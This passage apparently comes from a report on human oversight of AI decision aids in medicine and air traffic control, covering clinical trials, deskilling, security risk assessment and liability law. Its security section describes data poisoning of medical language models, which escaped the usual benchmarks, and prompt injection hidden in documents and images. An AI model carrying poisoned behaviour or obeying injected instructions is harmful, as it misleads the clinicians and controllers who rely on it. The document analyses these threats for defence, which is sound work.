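*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read it, and helped them detect cancers.

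The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out a rate more than 20 per cent higher than the standard one. It passed narrowly, since the confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The observed reduction of 12 per cent could be due to chance.

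Screening with AI support detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for standard screening. Both correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. AI support also reduced radiologists' reading by 44 per cent, according to an earlier analysis cited in ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

A simulator can reproduce the mammogram but not the following two years, when missed cancers come to light. The trial also tested radiologists at their normal pace, with cancer as rare as it usually is, and random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the two groups of women explain the result. But the interval cancer rate reflects everything that changed, including the move from two readers to one for many mammograms, so it cannot show how often radiologists followed wrong advice. A screening programme may be able to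 accept that because it needs to know whether the whole arrangement works, but a designer who wants to improve the AI's display needs to know how often radiologists follow correct and incorrect advice separately.

### A language-model assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses an assistant called AI Consult. While a clinician fills in a patient's record, a language model checks the entries in the background. A green tick means it found no problem, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red pop-up warns of a serious concern. The clinician has to acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but still makes every decision.

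Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report a randomised trial from 2025 with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the assistant and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the assistant, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The trial therefore did not establish a benefit to patients. Records were better with the assistant, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston suggests that better reasoning may change outcomes very little because many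 patients in primary care have conditions that clear up without treatment.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged about 92 per cent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5 per cent of these cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The experts considered the clinician's choice justified in 28.4 per cent. Clinicians in this trial seem to have neglected good advice more often than they followed bad advice, which was the danger in the experiments with nurses and Pakistani physicians.

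The field trial is much less informative about bad advice. The experts judged only 42 of the 1,000 alerts unsafe or inappropriate to any degree, too few for a precise estimate of how often clinicians follow such advice. Deaths and hospital admissions were so rare that the researchers estimated they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference. Seeded errors can provide many more chances to observe a mistake, with no risk to patients if the cases are simulated.

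Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, had already studied nearly the same assistant over 39,849 visits. Physicians reviewed a sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had used the assistant, and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among those who had. OpenAI, whose model the assistant used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

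The study used a "shadow mode" that other field trials could copy. For clinicians without access, the assistant still checked each record and stored its alerts but did not display them, so the researchers could see how often people left a serious problem uncorrected when nobody had warned them. In the first month, clinicians who saw the red alerts did only slightly better than those who did not, even though Penda judged the alerts to be generally good. Penda then coached clinicians and told them how they ranked against colleagues, and they began to act on far more of the alerts. However, the measure counts every red alert left unresolved, so clinicians do better on it by following wrong alerts as well as right ones.

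Watching clinicians at work also exposed problems that a test with a few users would probably miss. The assistant became slow when many clinicians used it at once. Some clinicians filled in the record after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so even correct advice arrived too late.

### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

Field studies can also last long enough to measure whether people lose skill. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced an AI for finding polyps, which are growths in the bowel. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the study, in which Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become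 cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

The fall is large, but the study could not establish that AI caused it. The patients in the two periods differed, and Zhou doubts that statistical adjustment fully corrected for this. The study did not report how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal variation could have contributed.

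A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
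|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced endoscopists while they used it. Neither they nor the experienced endoscopists changed significantly between the first period and the last. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out a loss of skill, because the confidence interval for experienced endoscopists includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the one in Poland.

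In Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed endoscopists at one centre for three years and found no decline in their unaided detection of adenomas. But Henry and East noticed that invasive cancer was found in 1.8 per cent of patients examined without AI and 0.7 per cent of those examined with it. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), they suggest that the AI draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The researchers reply in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, 31 cancers against 16, and that unmeasured differences between patients are a more likely explanation. Both sides agree that nobody yet knows whether finding more adenomas with AI prevents cancer. A stable detection rate is therefore weak evidence that endoscopists have kept the skill that matters most to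 patients.

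## Security: testing an assistant against attack

In a seeded-error test, researchers choose which wrong advice to plant and make sure it harms nobody. An attacker can also plant wrong advice, and will do so when it causes the most damage. Stroeve and colleagues define a security incident as a deliberate act by an attacker that may interrupt or disrupt operations. An accidental failure with the same effect falls under safety.

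Some errors can be hard to classify as faults or attacks. For example, an assistant might predict how close two aircraft at the same altitude will pass and warn the air traffic controller if the distance will be under five nautical miles, the minimum the controller must maintain. Suppose two aircraft are about to pass 4.6 miles apart, but the position feed shows one of them 0.8 miles too far from the other. The assistant predicts 5.4 miles and gives no warning. Either a badly calibrated receiver or somebody transmitting false positions could cause the error in the feed.

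The controller loses the same warning whether a receiver is faulty or an attacker corrupts the data, but the risk is different. A faulty receiver is just as wrong when traffic is light as when it is heavy. If an error of this size hides a real conflict on one occasion in 500 (an invented figure), the fault will usually do no harm, but an attacker can wait for that occasion. Backups also give less protection against an attack than against a fault. If two independent position sources each fail in one hour out of 1,000, both will fail in the same hour about once in a million hours, but an attacker who gets into a network that carries both can corrupt them together. Even 300,000 advisories without an incident in random testing are weak evidence about the unusual cases that an attacker will look for.

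Staff who notice a strange position feed usually can't tell whether someone caused it deliberately. In European aviation law, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/203* (2023) defines an information security event to include a possible breach and a previously unknown situation that may be relevant to security. The organisation therefore has to investigate the feed before it knows the cause.

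### Threats particular to AI

Attackers can disable an assistant's server or cut its data link, as they can with any networked software. They can also attack the AI itself. In data poisoning, they add malicious data to the training set so that the model performs badly or behaves as they want. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, a standard the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published in December 2025, warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

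In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of text for training language models. They replaced 0.001 per cent of the training text with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to make harmful medical statements, yet they did as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks, so an assessor who relied on those benchmarks would have had no reason to reject them. Alber and colleagues also built a filter that compared the models' statements with a database of known medical relationships. It caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content.

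Other attackers manipulate the model's input rather than the model itself. A slightly altered image may look normal to a person but still make the model fail. Assistants built on language models face a related threat called indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the assistant will read. The assistant may then follow these instructions as if its user had written them. For example, instructions hidden in a supplier's bulletin might make a maintenance assistant leave a warning out of its summary.

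In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), Clusmann and colleagues hid instructions in medical images, where people would not easily notice them, and made 594 attacks on four commercial models. All four were susceptible and could produce harmful output. Newer models have since replaced them, so an assessor would have to repeat the attacks to learn how a current assistant responds. The study did not measure how often a doctor would have rejected the harmful output.

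Attackers may also steal a model. Theft does not change the assistant's advice, but the thief can study the copy to find inputs that make the assistant fail.

### A risk assessment with SecRAM

Most European air traffic research projects assess such threats with the Security Risk Assessment Methodology (SecRAM) from the SESAR research programme. According to SINTEF's *Integrating cyber security in the European ATM research and development projects*, users of SecRAM identify possible targets, evaluate the impact of attacks, look for vulnerabilities, assess the threats, and set security requirements that reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

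Assessors first identify the assets. Primary assets are intangible functions, services, processes or information whose loss would harm air traffic management. For the conflict assistant, they include the warnings and the aircraft positions. Supporting assets are the tangible things these depend on, such as receivers, the server, the stored model and the people who use and maintain the system. In *Towards cybersecurity risk assessment for future ATM*, Stelkens-Kobsch, Morlang and colleagues recommend drawing a diagram of how the assets depend on one another. An ordinary diagram of the system's functions may leave out the maintenance technician, who could let an attacker in.

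The assessors then ask how somebody could attack each supporting asset and what harm would follow. Harm includes lost capacity as well as danger to people, so an attack that only delays flights still counts.

The likelihood of an attack is harder to judge than that of a mechanical fault. IATA's *Conceptual Framework for Threat Assessment and Risk Management* (2025), which covers aviation security in general, defines likelihood as the probability that someone attempts an attack, given their intent and capability. Assessors can count how often a receiver has broken down, but past attacks are a poor guide to what a new attacker wants or can do.

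Part of an assessment of the conflict assistant might look like this, with invented ratings:

| Threat | Impact | Likelihood | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody sends false aircraft positions | High: the assistant misses a conflict | Medium | Compare two independent position sources and raise an alarm if they disagree | A shift too small to set off the alarm |
| Somebody poisons the training data | High: the assistant misses conflicts in one rare traffic pattern | Low | Record where the data came from and test on data from another source | A pattern that the test data do not contain |
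| Somebody overloads the server | Medium: the controller loses the assistant in heavy traffic | Medium | Isolate the network and train controllers to work without the assistant | A heavier workload until the assistant returns |
| Somebody copies the model | Low at first, but the copy makes other attacks easier | Low | Restrict and log access to the model | An employee who misuses authorised access |

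In the first row, some risk remains because an attacker can make changes too small to trigger the alarm. Suppose that the two position sources normally differ by up to 0.3 miles, so the provider sets the alarm at 0.5 miles. The 0.8-mile error in the earlier example would set it off, but an attacker could shift an aircraft's reported position by 0.4 miles without doing so. Designers could counter this by making the assistant warn at 5.5 miles instead of 5. A constant shift of up to 0.5 miles in one aircraft's reported position could not then hide a real conflict. But controllers would get more unnecessary warnings and might begin to ignore them, and an attacker who shifted both aircraft's reported positions could still hide a conflict.

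Assessors who rate each threat separately can also underestimate the total risk. Stelkens-Kobsch and colleagues point out that several threats may each pose a low risk alone but a much higher one when an expert attacker combines them. For example, someone with a technician's password might both falsify the positions and switch off the alarm.

### When an operator would notice

Up to EASA's Level 2, the operator can reject the assistant's advice. A designer can count the operator as a security control only if the operator has information that the attacker has not changed, can see that it conflicts with the advice, and has time to compare the two.

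If an attacker has poisoned the conflict assistant's training data, the radar display still shows the true positions, so an attentive controller can see two aircraft converging and act without a warning. If the attacker has falsified the positions in a feed that both the assistant and the display use, the two will match. Even an excellent controller may notice nothing until a pilot reports a different position or another aircraft's collision avoidance system goes off.

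Having correct information on the screen does not guarantee that operators will detect wrong advice either. Participants in the nursing experiment could see accurate patient data and still made worse judgements when the AI's prediction was misleading. An attacker can also choose when to attack. In the earlier invented example, operators missed 40 per cent of wrong advice on average, but an attacker who waited for a busy period would succeed 60 per cent of the time.

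There is little direct evidence on how air traffic controllers cope with cyber-attacks. According to SESAR JU, the partnership that runs the SESAR programme, eight controllers took part in the final validation exercise of a cyber-attack simulator in February 2025, which was meant to assess and improve their awareness and preparedness. Eight people are too few to show that controllers rarely miss attacks, and controllers in an exercise about cyber-attacks have more reason to suspect one than on an ordinary shift.

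Where a design relies on human oversight to reduce a risk, ETSI requires developers or the organisations that run the system to build technical measures that support the oversight, and to verify that those measures work. For the conflict assistant, assessors could run one set of trials in which only the advice is wrong and another in which the display is wrong too. If controllers catch most errors in the first set and almost none in the second, more training will help less than a second source of position data.

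### What ETSI's baseline adds over the life cycle

A SecRAM assessment describes the risks of a design at one point in its development. ETSI's standard sets out 13 principles covering design, development, deployment, maintenance and the end of the system's life. It also assigns duties to developers, the organisations that run the system, and those who control the data.

During design, developers must consider AI-specific attacks and give the assistant access only to the other systems it needs. They must tell the organisation that runs the assistant about any threat they cannot resolve, and that organisation must inform the users. In the example, controllers would learn that a small shift in position might not trigger the alarm.

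During development, anyone who uses public training data must record where it came from and how they obtained it, so that they can check later reports of poisoning against their own data. Developers must also publish digital fingerprints of the model's components so that buyers can check that nobody has altered them. Before the assistant enters service, both the developer and the organisation that will run it must test it. Once it is in service, the organisation must log what the system and its users do. When the organisation retires the system, it must securely delete the relevant data and configuration details.

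Some of the most useful provisions are only recommendations. ETSI says developers "should" treat a major update as a new version and test its security again, and that testers "should" be independent. A developer could therefore meet every mandatory requirement without an outside security test. The standard also sets no success rate that an assistant must reach under attack. ETSI acknowledges a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after developers apply controls.

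### What aviation rules require

The Commission's regulation on information security, known as Part-IS, has applied since 22 February 2026. It covers information systems in general, including any AI assistants an organisation uses. *Part-IS is now fully applicable* (Papageorgiou, 2026) lists airlines, maintenance organisations, air traffic service providers and training organisations among those that must comply.

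Each organisation has to identify the equipment, data and services that an attack could affect, along with its connections to other organisations. It rates each risk to aviation safety by how likely the threat is and how serious the consequences would be, and it must treat any unacceptable risks. It has to update the assessment when these elements or connections change, as they would when an air traffic service provider introduced the conflict assistant.

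Under the regulation, a separate company that supplies aircraft positions analyses how an attack could affect its own service and gives the analysis to the air traffic service provider, which judges the effect on safety. The supplier may not know that an assistant now depends on its data, so the provider has to work out how an attack on that data could affect the controller through the assistant.

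Organisations must also be able to detect when an assistant departs from its normal performance. Validation trials can help establish that baseline. If the conflict assistant gave between eight and twelve warnings per 1,000 flights in realistic trials, a week with only three would call for an investigation, because the drop might be due to a change in traffic or to an attack.

When an organisation learns of an incident or vulnerability that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety, it must notify its authority at once and send a report within 72 hours, unless exceptional circumstances prevent this. It must also inform whoever designed the affected system. It must contain the attack and return the affected systems to a safe state within a recovery time it set beforehand. For an assistant, the safe state may be "off", provided controllers can handle the traffic without it.

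### Security measures that harm safety

The Commission forbids organisations from treating a security risk in a way that creates a new unacceptable risk to safety. Security measures can easily create such risks. A workstation that locks after ten minutes without keyboard input keeps intruders out, but may lock out a controller who has spent those ten minutes watching the screen and talking to pilots. A filter that blocks implausible positions may discard real data from an aircraft in an emergency descent.

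Stroeve and colleagues mention security measures that hide safety-relevant information. For example, a designer might remove the assistant's uncertainty estimate from the display because an attacker could use it to find weak spots. Controllers would then lose one of the few signs that advice needs a closer look.

EASA has presented a five-step method for finding such conflicts. Assessors describe the security measure and the threat it addresses, choose experts from the affected areas of safety, assess the effects, rate them, and recommend ways to reduce any harm. For the automatic lock, they would consult controllers, who could explain that they often work without touching the keyboard. The provider might then control access at the operations room door, or lock only the settings and leave the traffic display visible.

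Separate teams can miss these conflicts if each works only from its own list of risks. The *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment Guide* (2023) from CANSO, the trade association of air traffic service providers, favours a common approach to risk because this helps organisations manage connected security, safety, business and environmental effects together. A shared method lets the same people consider both safety and security, but they still have to decide how much safety to give up for security.

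### Why security methods lag behind

Stroeve and colleagues think security is probably the domain that most urgently needs better methods. Of the 15 methods in their toolbox, nine cover safety but just four cover security, and SecRAM is the only one devoted to security alone. People have only recently begun to apply security methods to AI, and Stroeve and colleagues expect any method to lag behind because AI changes so quickly.

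SecRAM has practical problems. Bernsmed, Bour and colleagues (2022) found that most users liked the method but were less satisfied with applying it in their projects (*An evaluation of practitioners' perceptions of a security risk assessment methodology*). SecRAM comes with spreadsheets of typical assets, threats and vulnerabilities, but according to Stelkens-Kobsch and colleagues, these are rarely updated, and many project teams struggle to find the relevant entries. A team that works only from an old list may protect its servers but overlook instructions hidden in a document the assistant reads.

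*Air Traffic Management Security in the Digital Age* describes an enhanced version of the method that traces how an attack on one part of the system spreads to others. Exercises to validate it are under way. This version could help assess an assistant that depends on several outside sources of data, although assessors could not use the tracing to estimate how likely an attack is.

Project timing adds to the problem because a prototype in a simulator often has no live data feeds or real attackers, so its developers may see little reason to assess security yet. Stroeve and colleagues left security out of their worked assessment of a runway assistant, although they list SecRAM as usable from technology level 2. By the time a prototype connects to real data, the assistant and the controller's display may already share a position feed, and adding a second one will be expensive.

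## Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility means being in charge of a task. Accountability means having to answer for it to somebody, such as an employer or a regulator. Liability means being legally bound to bear the consequences, for example by paying damages to people injured in an accident (civil liability) or serving a sentence (criminal liability).

Responsibility, accountability and liability can fall on different parties. For example, a doctor might accept the dose an AI assistant proposes and prescribe far too much of a drug for a child. The doctor is responsible for the prescription. The hospital's medical director, who approved the assistant, is accountable to the health authority and has to explain why nobody tested it on children's records. If a court finds that the developer knew about the weakness and left it out of the instructions, the developer may be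 liable for the harm.

These terms are used in different ways. Stroeve and colleagues treat accepting the consequences of one's decisions as part of responsibility. They also mention the "problem of many hands", which arises in complex organisations when several parties' faults contribute to one accident.

In 2011, liability in air traffic management fell mainly on the operators responsible for control and navigation. Contissa (2011), in *Addressing Liability of Automated Systems in Air Traffic Management*, expected automation to change this, but according to the SafeTeam Consortium, liability still falls on the controller who decides how to resolve a conflict. Developers, service providers and controllers have no formal understanding of how they share accountability for a decision that a digital assistant informed, and the consortium calls this a "liability gap".

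### Four kinds of accident

Stroeve and colleagues distinguish four kinds of accident involving a controller and an AI. The examples below use a hypothetical assistant that proposes altitudes to keep aircraft apart.

| What happens | Example | Where a claim would probably start |
|---|---|---|
| The AI errs and the operator cannot override it | The assistant sends a wrong altitude straight to an aircraft, and the cancel function fails | The developer, or the organisation that installed the assistant |
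| The operator errs without using the AI | The controller has switched the assistant off and assigns an altitude that another aircraft occupies | The controller and the controller's employer |
| The operator follows wrong advice | The assistant proposes an occupied altitude, and the controller assigns it | Any of them |
| The operator ignores right advice | The assistant proposes a free altitude, but the controller assigns an occupied one | The controller, though the display may have hidden the advice or made it hard to believe |

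Stroeve and colleagues expect courts to find the first two kinds of accident more straightforward, because one side clearly made the fatal decision. When an operator follows wrong advice, the accident takes two mistakes, and either party can say that the other should have prevented it. When an operator ignores correct advice, the assistant worked, but the operator was using independent judgement, as human oversight requires.

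An operator who cannot tell good advice from bad therefore risks blame whether they follow it or reject it. As the lawyer Htin points out in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, social workers who use predictive software are already in this position. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, and for the bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

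Following advice that turns out to be wrong can even be the best available decision. Suppose that a controller has to choose between two altitudes. The assistant is right 95 per cent of the time, the controller alone is right 85 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent (invented figures). They disagree in 18.5 per cent of cases:

0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.1425 + 0.0425 = 0.185

The assistant is right in 0.1425/0.185, or 77 per cent, of these disagreements. A controller with no time to check should therefore follow it, unless following wrong advice does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. Following it will still be a mistake in 23 per cent of disagreements. A court will see only the case that ended badly, and may find it hard to imagine how sensible the decision looked beforehand.

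### The argument from final authority

The case for holding an operator liable for following wrong advice can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. The operator had final authority and could have rejected the advice.
2. Anyone with such authority has a legal duty to use it with reasonable care.
3. A reasonably careful operator would have recognised that the advice was wrong.
4. The operator followed the advice, and this caused the harm.
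5. Therefore, the operator is liable.

Few lawyers would dispute the second premise, and the fourth is a matter of fact. The first is weaker than it looks because, as the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) argues in a commentary on air taxis, people can be formally responsible for an outcome they have no practical way to influence. A court would therefore have to ask whether the operator had a real chance to use the override.

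Most disputes will be about the third premise. The organisation may itself have encouraged reliance, for instance by demanding a written reason for every rejection but none for an acceptance. The Kenyan clinics that ranked clinicians by how they dealt with the assistant's alerts had good reason, since clinicians were neglecting sound advice. But a clinic with such a ranking would find it awkward to argue that a clinician should have been more sceptical when the advice was wrong.

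Poor explanations also weaken the premise. If the assistant shows neither its reasons nor its uncertainty, even a careful operator may have nothing to check. Htin gives the example of a tool that finds tumours from image patterns that people cannot see. A doctor cannot verify that tool's output, even if the hospital asks them to.

A lack of training can have the same effect. Htin cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, in which the autothrottle malfunctioned and the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. Htin argues that pilots need practice in recognising the symptoms of such a failure, and that an organisation is negligent if it does not provide this practice. American railway rules already require training on the limits of automated train control.

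An operator can still be at fault despite these objections. For example, a controller would struggle to justify accepting a dangerous proposal in a gale if they had a correct radar picture and a minute to spare, and had already learned that the assistant is unreliable in strong winds.

A seeded-error test can provide evidence on the third premise. If 12 of 20 competent controllers followed the same wrong advice in a realistic simulation, it would be hard to argue that any careful controller would have rejected it. The result would not be conclusive, because a court can find a whole profession's habits careless. The result would also show that the employer knew about the danger before the accident, which might tempt an employer not to run the test. However, failing to investigate a foreseeable risk can itself be negligent.

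### Just culture

Just culture is the principle that staff should not be punished for honest mistakes that a competent colleague would also have made. Its main purpose is to keep people reporting errors, so that others can learn from them. EU law on reporting aviation incidents protects actions that match a person's experience and training, but not gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. How far a provider can fairly blame its controllers therefore depends partly on how much it has taught them about the assistant.

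Stroeve and colleagues argue that the principle should protect an operator who made an honest judgement, reasonable at the time, about whether to follow the AI's advice or intervene. But an employer's policy cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges under national criminal law or a victim's family from suing. Stroeve and colleagues want arguments that will stand up in court, and fear that one or two accidents followed by prosecutions could undo decades of work on safety culture.

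An employer can pay damages for a controller's honest mistake without disciplining the controller, so just culture need not deprive victims of compensation. The conflict between just culture and criminal law is harder to resolve, because a controller who fears prosecution has a reason not to report near misses involving the assistant.

An air traffic provider could look for early signs that controllers have lost confidence in fair treatment by running a safety culture questionnaire before and after introducing an assistant. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, has a 48-question version that covers just culture and reporting. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), 33 European states have used it.

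### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly absorbs blame that would otherwise fall on the system's designers and owners.

Htin's main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The automated system had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television programme. Uber reached a settlement with the victim's family. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Htin argues that the driver's distraction was a predictable result of asking a person to watch a largely reliable machine, and that focusing on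 the distraction diverted attention from the design.

Critics can reply that the driver did something plainly careless, and that a tedious job does not excuse it. They can also say that the person blamed is often not the one who pays. Uber settled the family's claim, and employers commonly pay for their employees' negligence. In the United States, people harmed by a federal air traffic controller's negligence at work must sue the government instead of the controller. The crumple zone therefore describes criminal charges and public reputation better than it describes who pays damages.

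Another objection is that operators who know they will never face consequences may check less carefully. This is plausible for carelessness, but the objection is weaker when people cannot see the error. The nurses in the Ohio State University experiment could not reliably tell when the AI was misleading them, and a threat of punishment would not have given them that ability. In the Uber case, both views can be right, since a driver can be careless in a job the company designed badly.

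### Überlingen in the courts

Courts ruled on an advisory system after the Überlingen collision of 2002, which killed 71 people. The collision avoidance system TCAS told the crew of a Tupolev to climb and the crew of a Boeing to descend, but the Tupolev's crew obeyed a controller who told them to descend. Following TCAS would probably have saved them, yet the Spanish courts held its manufacturers liable.

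The victims' families sued two American companies, Honeywell and ACSS, in Barcelona, where the Tupolev had been heading. They alleged three defects, and Rodríguez Fernández (2015) reports how each court treated those claims in *La responsabilidad internacional del fabricante por productos*.

| Alleged defect | Trial court, 2010 | Appeal court, 2012 | Supreme Court, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS did not reverse its instructions when the Tupolev kept descending | Not proven | Proven | Proven |
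| The manufacturers had not corrected known faults in the software | Not proven | Proven | Rejected, because the rules required them to build the version that the American authority had approved |
| The pilot's guide did not make clear that TCAS takes priority over a controller | Proven | Proven | Proven |

In the Überlingen case, the trial court awarded about $10.5 million for 30 deaths. Starrantino and Finocchiaro (2012) report that the appeal court raised the award to $66.5 million and held the manufacturers exclusively and fully liable.

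The pilot's guide matters most for the makers of assistants, because all three courts held that an instruction missing from it made the product defective, even though the advice to the Tupolev had been correct. A developer should therefore tell users what to do when the assistant contradicts another source. The Supreme Court's decision on the software shows that regulatory approval can be a defence, but only for the part of the design that the rules dictated. *Risk Regulation Through Liability Allocation* calls the judgment a landmark on product defects and the defences available to manufacturers.

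A Swiss criminal court had examined the role of the company that ran the air traffic service in the same accident. Starrantino and Finocchiaro report that prosecutors charged eight of its employees with negligent homicide. In 2007, the court gave three managers suspended one-year sentences and a fourth employee a suspended fine, and acquitted the other four. The judges found that the convicted employees could have fixed known safety deficiencies but had not. The German accident investigators had named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent as the immediate causes.

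The convictions show that criminal blame can extend beyond the operator. They leave open how the court would have treated the controller, because a relative of some of the victims had killed him in 2004.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Since 1985, people in the EU have been able to claim compensation for harm from defective products without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. According to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, the EU updated these rules in 2024. The new directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the old rules continue to apply to earlier products.

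Each member state must pass its own law to implement the directive, and some are late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet presented its bill to parliament. Until a country passes its law, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company.

Under the directive, software, including AI, is a product. The manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to provide a necessary security update while it still controls the software. The rules cover death, injury and damage to private property. They do not cover purely financial losses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, so an airline could not use them to recover the cost of delays caused by a poor landing sequence.

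A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so wrong advice does not by itself prove that an assistant is defective. An assistant that is right 97 times in 100 might meet that standard, particularly if its instructions state its limits. But courts also have to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. A developer who knows that busy users tend to accept advice unchecked will find it harder to argue that those users should have checked all of it.

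A manufacturer whose defective product causes harm owes the victim full compensation even if someone else's mistake contributed. If a controller carelessly followed wrong advice from a defective assistant, a passenger could therefore claim the whole amount from the developer, who could then try to recover part of it from the controller's employer. If technical complexity makes a defect or its causal role excessively difficult to prove, the victim need only show that it is likely, and the court will presume it unless the manufacturer disproves it. Records of what the assistant displayed and how the developer tested it may decide the outcome.

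The directive does not govern claims based on the fault of an operator, hospital or air traffic service provider. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive for such claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. Its preamble said it did not need to cover cases in which the AI only gave advice and a person then decided, because the harm could be traced to the person's decision. The proposal would therefore have made little difference to most claims about assistants.

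The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for trying again. Lawmakers are divided, as Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). For now, whether an operator or employer was at fault depends on national law.

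### Negligence and product liability in the United States

American victims can sue for negligence or under product liability law, which is mostly state law. A product can be defective in its manufacture, its design or its warnings, but courts differ on whether software counts as a product. The appeal court in the Barcelona case applied American law, so the case gives some idea of how such a claim might go.

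In negligence cases, courts often use a formula from Judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose that teaching controllers to recognise the assistant's errors costs $300,000 a year and lowers the annual chance of a $500 million accident by one in 1,000. The training costs less than the expected loss it prevents, which is $500,000 a year, so an employer who omits it is negligent under the Hand formula. The controller in the same accident may not be negligent under the formula, because if checking every proposal by hand would halt traffic, the burden of checking could be far larger than the expected loss.

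Htin wants courts to apply this reasoning to the organisations behind the operator. The organisation using the AI would have to design a workable human role and train people to handle failures, and the developer would have to show that the system was robust. After a harm that nobody can explain, courts would presume that the developer was negligent unless it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Victims would then not have to find a fault inside a neural network. But such standards may barely cover how people respond to advice, so a developer might avoid the presumption without testing the assistant with users.

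Other scholars prefer strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect, no matter how careful the manufacturer was. That would give developers a reason to prevent even failures that no standard covers. Htin objects that strict liability would discourage innovation and is poorly suited to systems that change after release. Neither approach determines how much blame belongs to an operator who had a fair chance to catch the error.

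### Assessing liability before deployment

The ALIAS project, which ran in two phases from 2011 to 2016, developed a method called the Legal Case to find liability problems while designers can still change an automated air traffic system. The method treats legal risk like other risks, by considering how likely an unwanted legal outcome is and how severe it would be. A lawyer with knowledge of aviation leads a team that includes engineers and human factors specialists. Contissa, Sartor and colleagues (2013), in *Classification and Argumentation Maps as support tools for liability assessment in ATM*, describe four steps:

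1. *Understand the context.* The team describes the system, works out how people and machines divide each task, and lists possible failures. A failure can be an active error that leads directly to an accident, such as a wrong instruction, or a hidden condition, such as poor maintenance.
2. *Identify liability issues.* Diagrams link each kind of failure to the parties who might be liable, such as the controller, the service provider or the manufacturer. The team then maps the arguments for holding each party liable, the counterarguments, and the replies to those.
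3. *Perform the legal analysis.* The team asks whether the parties can accept the resulting risks. If not, it proposes measures to reduce, increase or shift somebody's liability, for example through contracts or insurance, or recommends a change in the design.
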